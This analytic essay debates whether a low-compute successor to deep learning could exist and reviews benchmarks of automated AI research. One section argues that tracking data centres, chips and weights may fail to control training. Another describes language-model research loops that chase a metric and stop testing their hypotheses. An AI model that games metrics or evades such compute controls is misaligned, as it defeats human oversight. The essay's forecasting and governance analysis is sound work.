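By the age of 12, a child has heard roughly 100 million words, while the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that this difference isn't good evidence for an undiscovered algorithm that would save both data and compute.

One explanation is that people start with useful assumptions, some from evolution and some from years of experience. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised the game's objects so that players couldn't recognize them, players took more than 20 minutes. Evolution may also have supplied rewards, such as curiosity, that direct a child's learning. Like the password, these rewards could be short to write down but take a lot of compute to rediscover.

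Another explanation is that the brain needs less data because it is a larger network. Larger networks need fewer examples to reach a given loss, and the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, some 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A network that size would take a lot of compute to train.

A rough calculation shows how much compute a brain-sized network might need. Suppose it has one weight for each synapse. Learning from one token takes about six operations per weight, including the backward pass, or 9 × 10^14 in total. Ten tokens a second through the waking hours of a 12-year childhood would then take 1.8 × 10^24 operations, about 90 times the budget in Byrnes's headline claim. If only 1% of the weights were active for each token, the total would be 1.8 × 10^22, which is within that budget. Achieving this saving in practice would require a chip that could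 skip the inactive weights without losing speed.

Byrnes replies that the compute estimate rests mainly on the brain's rate of computation, not on how few examples people need. He also objects to the idea that the large amount of data from the senses explains human learning. More than 99% of that data is visual, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't require sight.

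He offers driving as a fairer comparison. No existing general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. The 2026 essay also says that some ideas are missing, but it gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need more than a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's current computer. The essay concludes that training human-level AI will probably take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer card can supply.

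### Why nobody has found it

Byrnes thinks such an algorithm could remain undiscovered despite its value, because some ideas take a long time to find, though he admits that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for well over a century despite a $1 million prize.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's language model Claude. This supports the narrow point, because a solution existed and generations of capable people had missed it. But it also counts against Byrnes's expectation in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models would help find the new paradigm only as ordinary research tools, much like a search engine or a code library. Claude's part in the proof went well beyond that.

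The proof doesn't show that a low-compute learning algorithm exists, or that a language model could find it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stresses that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. A computer can also check every step of a proof, whereas a new learning algorithm must be tested in experiments. Neuroskeptic (2026) makes the same distinction in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, writing as a neuroscientist whose work depends on evidence and experiments.

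Another objection, raised by a commenter in a discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, is that Mamba, RWKV, xLSTM and other alternatives roughly match transformers but don't greatly exceed them. That suggests a shared bottleneck, with most gains coming from scale. But these designs all learn by backpropagation, mostly from the same kind of text, so the bottleneck could equally be one of these shared features. Their results show that changing the architecture alone isn't enough, but provide little evidence about whether a different way of learning would help. The evidence on that question is the weak record of learning rules proposed to replace backpropagation.

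Researchers may also have overlooked good ideas because of the chips they had. The AI researcher Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware rather than because it is better in general. Cannell notes that manufacturers increasingly design chips around deep learning, so few people might work on improving an algorithm that did badly on those chips.

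The hardware lottery helps explain why a good algorithm might remain undiscovered, but it makes the fourth step of Byrnes's argument harder to accept. If researchers missed the algorithm because it runs inefficiently on graphics cards, it wouldn't run efficiently on a gaming card either. The forecast can hold only if they missed it for some other reason, or if they can rewrite it to suit the card once they understand it.

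### Whether networks already work like the cortex

Machine learning may already have the algorithm. The same commenter quotes Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". On this view, the cortex is a large network that learns to predict its input, as a language model does, and it seems mysterious only because nobody has recognized that it uses a familiar method. Another commenter, who has modelled other parts of the brain, thinks those parts are what language models lack, in which case human-level AI might be a language model with additions. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* similarly predicts that any human-level AI will use neural networks, and probably deep learning, whatever else is new about it.

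Byrnes replies that the differences are too large. People keep learning throughout their lives, they plan with a model of the world, and the circuits of the cortex don't look like the layers of a transformer. People also don't imitate the way language models do. A language model that sees a phrase in some context during pretraining becomes more likely to produce it there, while a person who hears something puzzling is more likely to ask what it means. But these differences don't show that the brain's method takes less compute. For instance, planning with a world model adds computation to each decision.

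By February 2026 Byrnes had stopped predicting that language models would plateau, because they can keep improving in some ways without ever matching people in others. He said he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do. He still thought they struggle more with tasks that are further from their training material. He doubts that they could fix this by training on their own conclusions, since they would make mistakes, learn them and then build on them.

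Results since then make a simple form of the third step harder to defend. GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical successful player, and no human text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes's own test is harder, requiring an AI to found a company and take it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If language models pass it, he will have been wrong about their limits, but an algorithm that needs far less training compute could still exist.

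### The first version may not be the cheap one

Even a correct theory of the brain might first produce an inefficient program. Ryan Greenblatt, who built the program search for ARC-AGI described earlier, argues in the same discussion that developers will have weak, wasteful versions of a new paradigm before they have good ones. They will probably combine these early versions with language models and run them on big clusters. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research in this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

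Transformers give some support to this. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but the field still took years to work it out. Greenblatt puts the chance of a sudden jump worth about 400 times as much compute at roughly 10% before AI can fully automate AI research. Greenblatt gives only about a 3% chance that a small team goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks, using fewer than 32 H100s and ahead of any larger group.

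Byrnes answers that a half-finished version of the brain's algorithm would be worse than language models at everything it could do, so few people would notice it or pay to scale it up. He thinks that once the algorithm did something impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further work might be enough to reach superintelligence. Another commenter doubts that a partial version would be so useless, because evolution works by small steps and each part of the brain's design must have been useful when it appeared. A third compares the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines through many cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

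The 2023 essay allows for a more compute-intensive first version than the 2025 essay does, because its estimate of one gaming card applies to an algorithm that researchers have already had three years to improve.

### What oversight could still do

Many plans for governing AI rely on training a leading model requiring a huge data centre, which governments can find and inspect. If Byrnes is right, this approach would stop working. Once the method was known, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence. Ten H100s are cheap to rent and almost impossible to track. Gaming cards are even more common, and people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023. Byrnes thinks knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would help governments only slightly.

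The research that leads to the algorithm would be no easier to control. Byrnes expects it to come from people who test small models and publish their results online. He points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and a court later found the restrictions unconstitutional. He sees some value in liability rules and in assurances that companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. But he thinks it is most important to work out how to control such systems before they look important, because he expects at most two years between the first impressive results and superintelligence.

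The case for tracking data centres is stronger at the other estimates in the table. A month-long run at Cannell's low figure would take about 390 data-centre cards, which many companies could rent, but a run at the high figure would take about 39,000, which few could hide. The 2026 essay on sample efficiency concludes that controls on training compute will probably stay useful. It is less confident about controls on running the finished system, which might fit on a consumer card even if training it took a data centre. Byrnes adds that someone would eventually leak the weights, and that adapting a trained model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Inspectors would therefore have to protect the weights as well as count the chips.

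## What automated AI researchers could change

Byrnes expects people to find the new paradigm, using language models as one of their tools. But AI systems now choose and run machine-learning experiments themselves. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. If such systems could turn a neglected idea into a working successor to deep learning, the wait might be much shorter than the 5 to 25 years Byrnes expects.

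### Idea, tuning and scale

Producing a successor involves three tasks, and a researcher can be good at one and poor at the others:

- **Having the idea.** Symbolic descent is stuck here, because Ndea has published no way to tell that a program is nearly right.
- **Making it work.** New methods usually do badly until someone has spent a long time adjusting them. Transformers have had nine years of this from thousands of engineers, and forward-forward has had four years from far fewer.
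- **Showing that it holds at scale.** RoboJEPA has a measured scaling curve, but most of the other candidates have only small results.

Automated researchers make the fastest progress where experiments are cheap and a program can score them, as with small puzzle-solving networks. Vakde's transformer costs 67 cents to train and test, so $1,000 would pay for about 1,500 variants. Local learning rules are also cheap to test on small images. Brain-like chips are a poor fit because someone has to manufacture each design, and a world model for robots eventually needs trials on a real arm.

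Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would be cheap to test, but partial progress toward it would be hard to measure. A full training run of 2 × 10^22 operations would take one H100 about 5,600 hours, which costs $14,000 at $2.50 an hour. However, Byrnes expects a half-finished version to do worse than language models at everything, so an agent that improves methods by following their scores would see little sign of progress until the algorithm was almost complete.

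### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at the second task, making a method work. Its eight open-ended research problems cover topics such as selecting training data, pretraining language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model studies the results before designing the next one. Human experts used the same coding agent, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100 for 40 hours, spread over at most five days.

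Jaffe and Sherburn calculated an efficiency multiplier for the compute spent on experiments. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best attempt on each problem as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match 40 hours of an expert's. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

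This multiplier measures the compute needed to find a good method, not the compute the method itself needs. An automated researcher could therefore be twice as efficient at finding methods even if the methods it finds save no compute.

The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Newer models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but the best result they can reach is improving more slowly.

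Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to judge the originality of 540 final submissions. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined published components, and some changed the structure of a component. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts, including failed ones.

The TasteVal results don't show that language models can't invent a new paradigm, because the human experts invented nothing either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. A short contest with a clear score rewards good use of known methods, whoever takes part. TasteVal is therefore good evidence about tuning but almost no evidence about who could come up with a new paradigm.

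Early work on a new paradigm would also lack such a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so the models had to devise their own tests of progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score, and they might also have slowed down without it.

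### How well AI judges ideas

Someone has to choose which idea to pursue before tuning starts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that choice in AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The models being tested then had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs.

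Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60% correct. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done no better than chance. Sarah Wang reported a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), in which newer models also scored near chance and Astra scored below it.

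People's advantage over models at finding a new paradigm may be smaller than these figures suggest. The 77% applies only to pairs in which researchers felt confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Experts would probably also disagree about a neglected paradigm, and the filtering removes such cases. TASTE shows that models often miss preferences that experts hold strongly, but not that experts can recognize a successor.

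In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI proposals with researchers' papers from 2026 on five points: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Language-model agents had searched papers published up to the end of 2025 and written more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, including world models.

Agreement on a point counts for more when it is rare among human papers. The weight is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree on that point with at least one of the human papers most similar to them. If 80% share a type of contribution with a similar paper but only 5% share a research plan, agreement on the plan counts about 13 times as much as agreement on the type of contribution.

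On this measure, the AI proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. The agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals still left a large gap.

When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, the ones that matched no human paper did worst. Overall, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success. This is evidence against the idea that a low match meant the agents had found good directions that people had missed. However, the experts only predicted success and didn't test it, and they could have undervalued unfamiliar approaches. Several of the six models were also small, fast ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best models may do better.

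### Why gains from small tests may vanish

The more variants an agent tries, the larger the best apparent improvement will tend to be by chance alone. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, and chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best change will seem to raise the score by about 1.6 points. Repeating that run with different random starting values would probably expose the mistake. The strongest human experts in TasteVal measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different starting values.

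Other gains are real in a small test but shrink with scale, as the crossing curves showed. An H100 can perform about 1.4 × 10^20 operations in forty hours, roughly 1/140,000 of the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4. An agent that ranks methods by tests of this size can't tell which advantages will last at larger scales.

Checking for this takes a lot of compute, however well an agent chooses its experiments. Testing 1,000 ideas at 10^19 operations each takes 10^22 operations. Training only the best ten with 1,000 times as much compute each takes 10^23, ten times as much as the whole search. A good researcher can scale up fewer ideas and extrapolate from medium-sized runs, as Zholus and colleagues did for RoboJEPA, but the further the extrapolation goes, the weaker the evidence.

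If Byrnes is right about compute, this obstacle mostly disappears, because training a complete system would cost about as much as 140 TasteVal attempts. The main obstacle would then be finding the idea.

Agents can also save compute by rejecting weak ideas before testing them. Foster, Weston, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, trained models to rank proposed experiments, because an agent can propose far more experiments than it has the compute to run. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models are getting better at predicting an experiment's score. Their error is about halfway between the error from simply repeating the previous score and the minimum set by random variation. But the models could see the results of earlier experiments on the same problem, which wouldn't exist for the first test of a new learning rule.

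### Who or what would find a successor

One view is that automated research will soon find the successor as AI progress speeds up. Jaffe and Sherburn explored how fast progress could speed up using the AI Futures Model, a forecast in which better AI speeds up AI research. One version assumes that AI's research judgment doubles with about every 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. When Jaffe and Sherburn used their own estimate of 4.6 points instead, the chance that improvements in research judgment alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution take less time than the last rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

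Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at choosing experiments, and the TASTE results give reason to doubt that. Faster research also might not produce a new paradigm, since all the gains could come from better deep learning.

Byrnes takes the second view, that people will find the successor. *Foom & Doom 1* gives examples of ideas that came surprisingly late, including wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which cleared up decades of confusion. Faster experiments probably wouldn't have produced either much sooner, so skill at choosing experiments may not help with ideas of this kind. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis counts against his view, though a computer could check that result. Byrnes adds that he may not care who makes the discovery,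 because his main concern is what happens afterwards.

The third view is that automated research will keep improving deep learning because the tools and feedback are already there. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a small-scale version of this tendency, in which research loops run by language models make minor improvements to whatever metric they are optimizing and stop testing the hypotheses behind their experiments. The paper's proposed remedy, for research on simulated four-legged robots, includes a permanent record of each prediction and its outcome, so that the system can't reinterpret a failed hypothesis later.

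AlphaEvolve's contribution to training Gemini also fits this view, since it made an existing process slightly faster. Deep learning developers can also adopt ideas from rival approaches. Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which suggests that OpenAI uses some form of the repeated layers found in small recursive networks.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Such a gap would favour continued improvement of deep learning, because tuning a method to raise a score is checkable and deciding which paradigm to pursue is not. Kapoor and colleagues don't rule out AI that improves itself, but they think the question needs evidence and have started a research organization that will study it. They also expect the pace of human and organizational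 change to limit how quickly AI transforms society, so even a proven successor to deep learning might take time to have much effect.

The evidence so far fits the third view best, but people and AI could also divide the work. A person could supply a neglected idea and let agents tune it for a few hundred dollars per attempt, which would help test whether some challengers do badly only because few people have worked on them. But the same agents can improve the deep learning baseline. At the sixfold yearly rate given earlier, a tenfold saving in compute equals about 15 months of ordinary progress. If automation doubled that pace, to 36-fold a year, the same saving would equal less than eight months.
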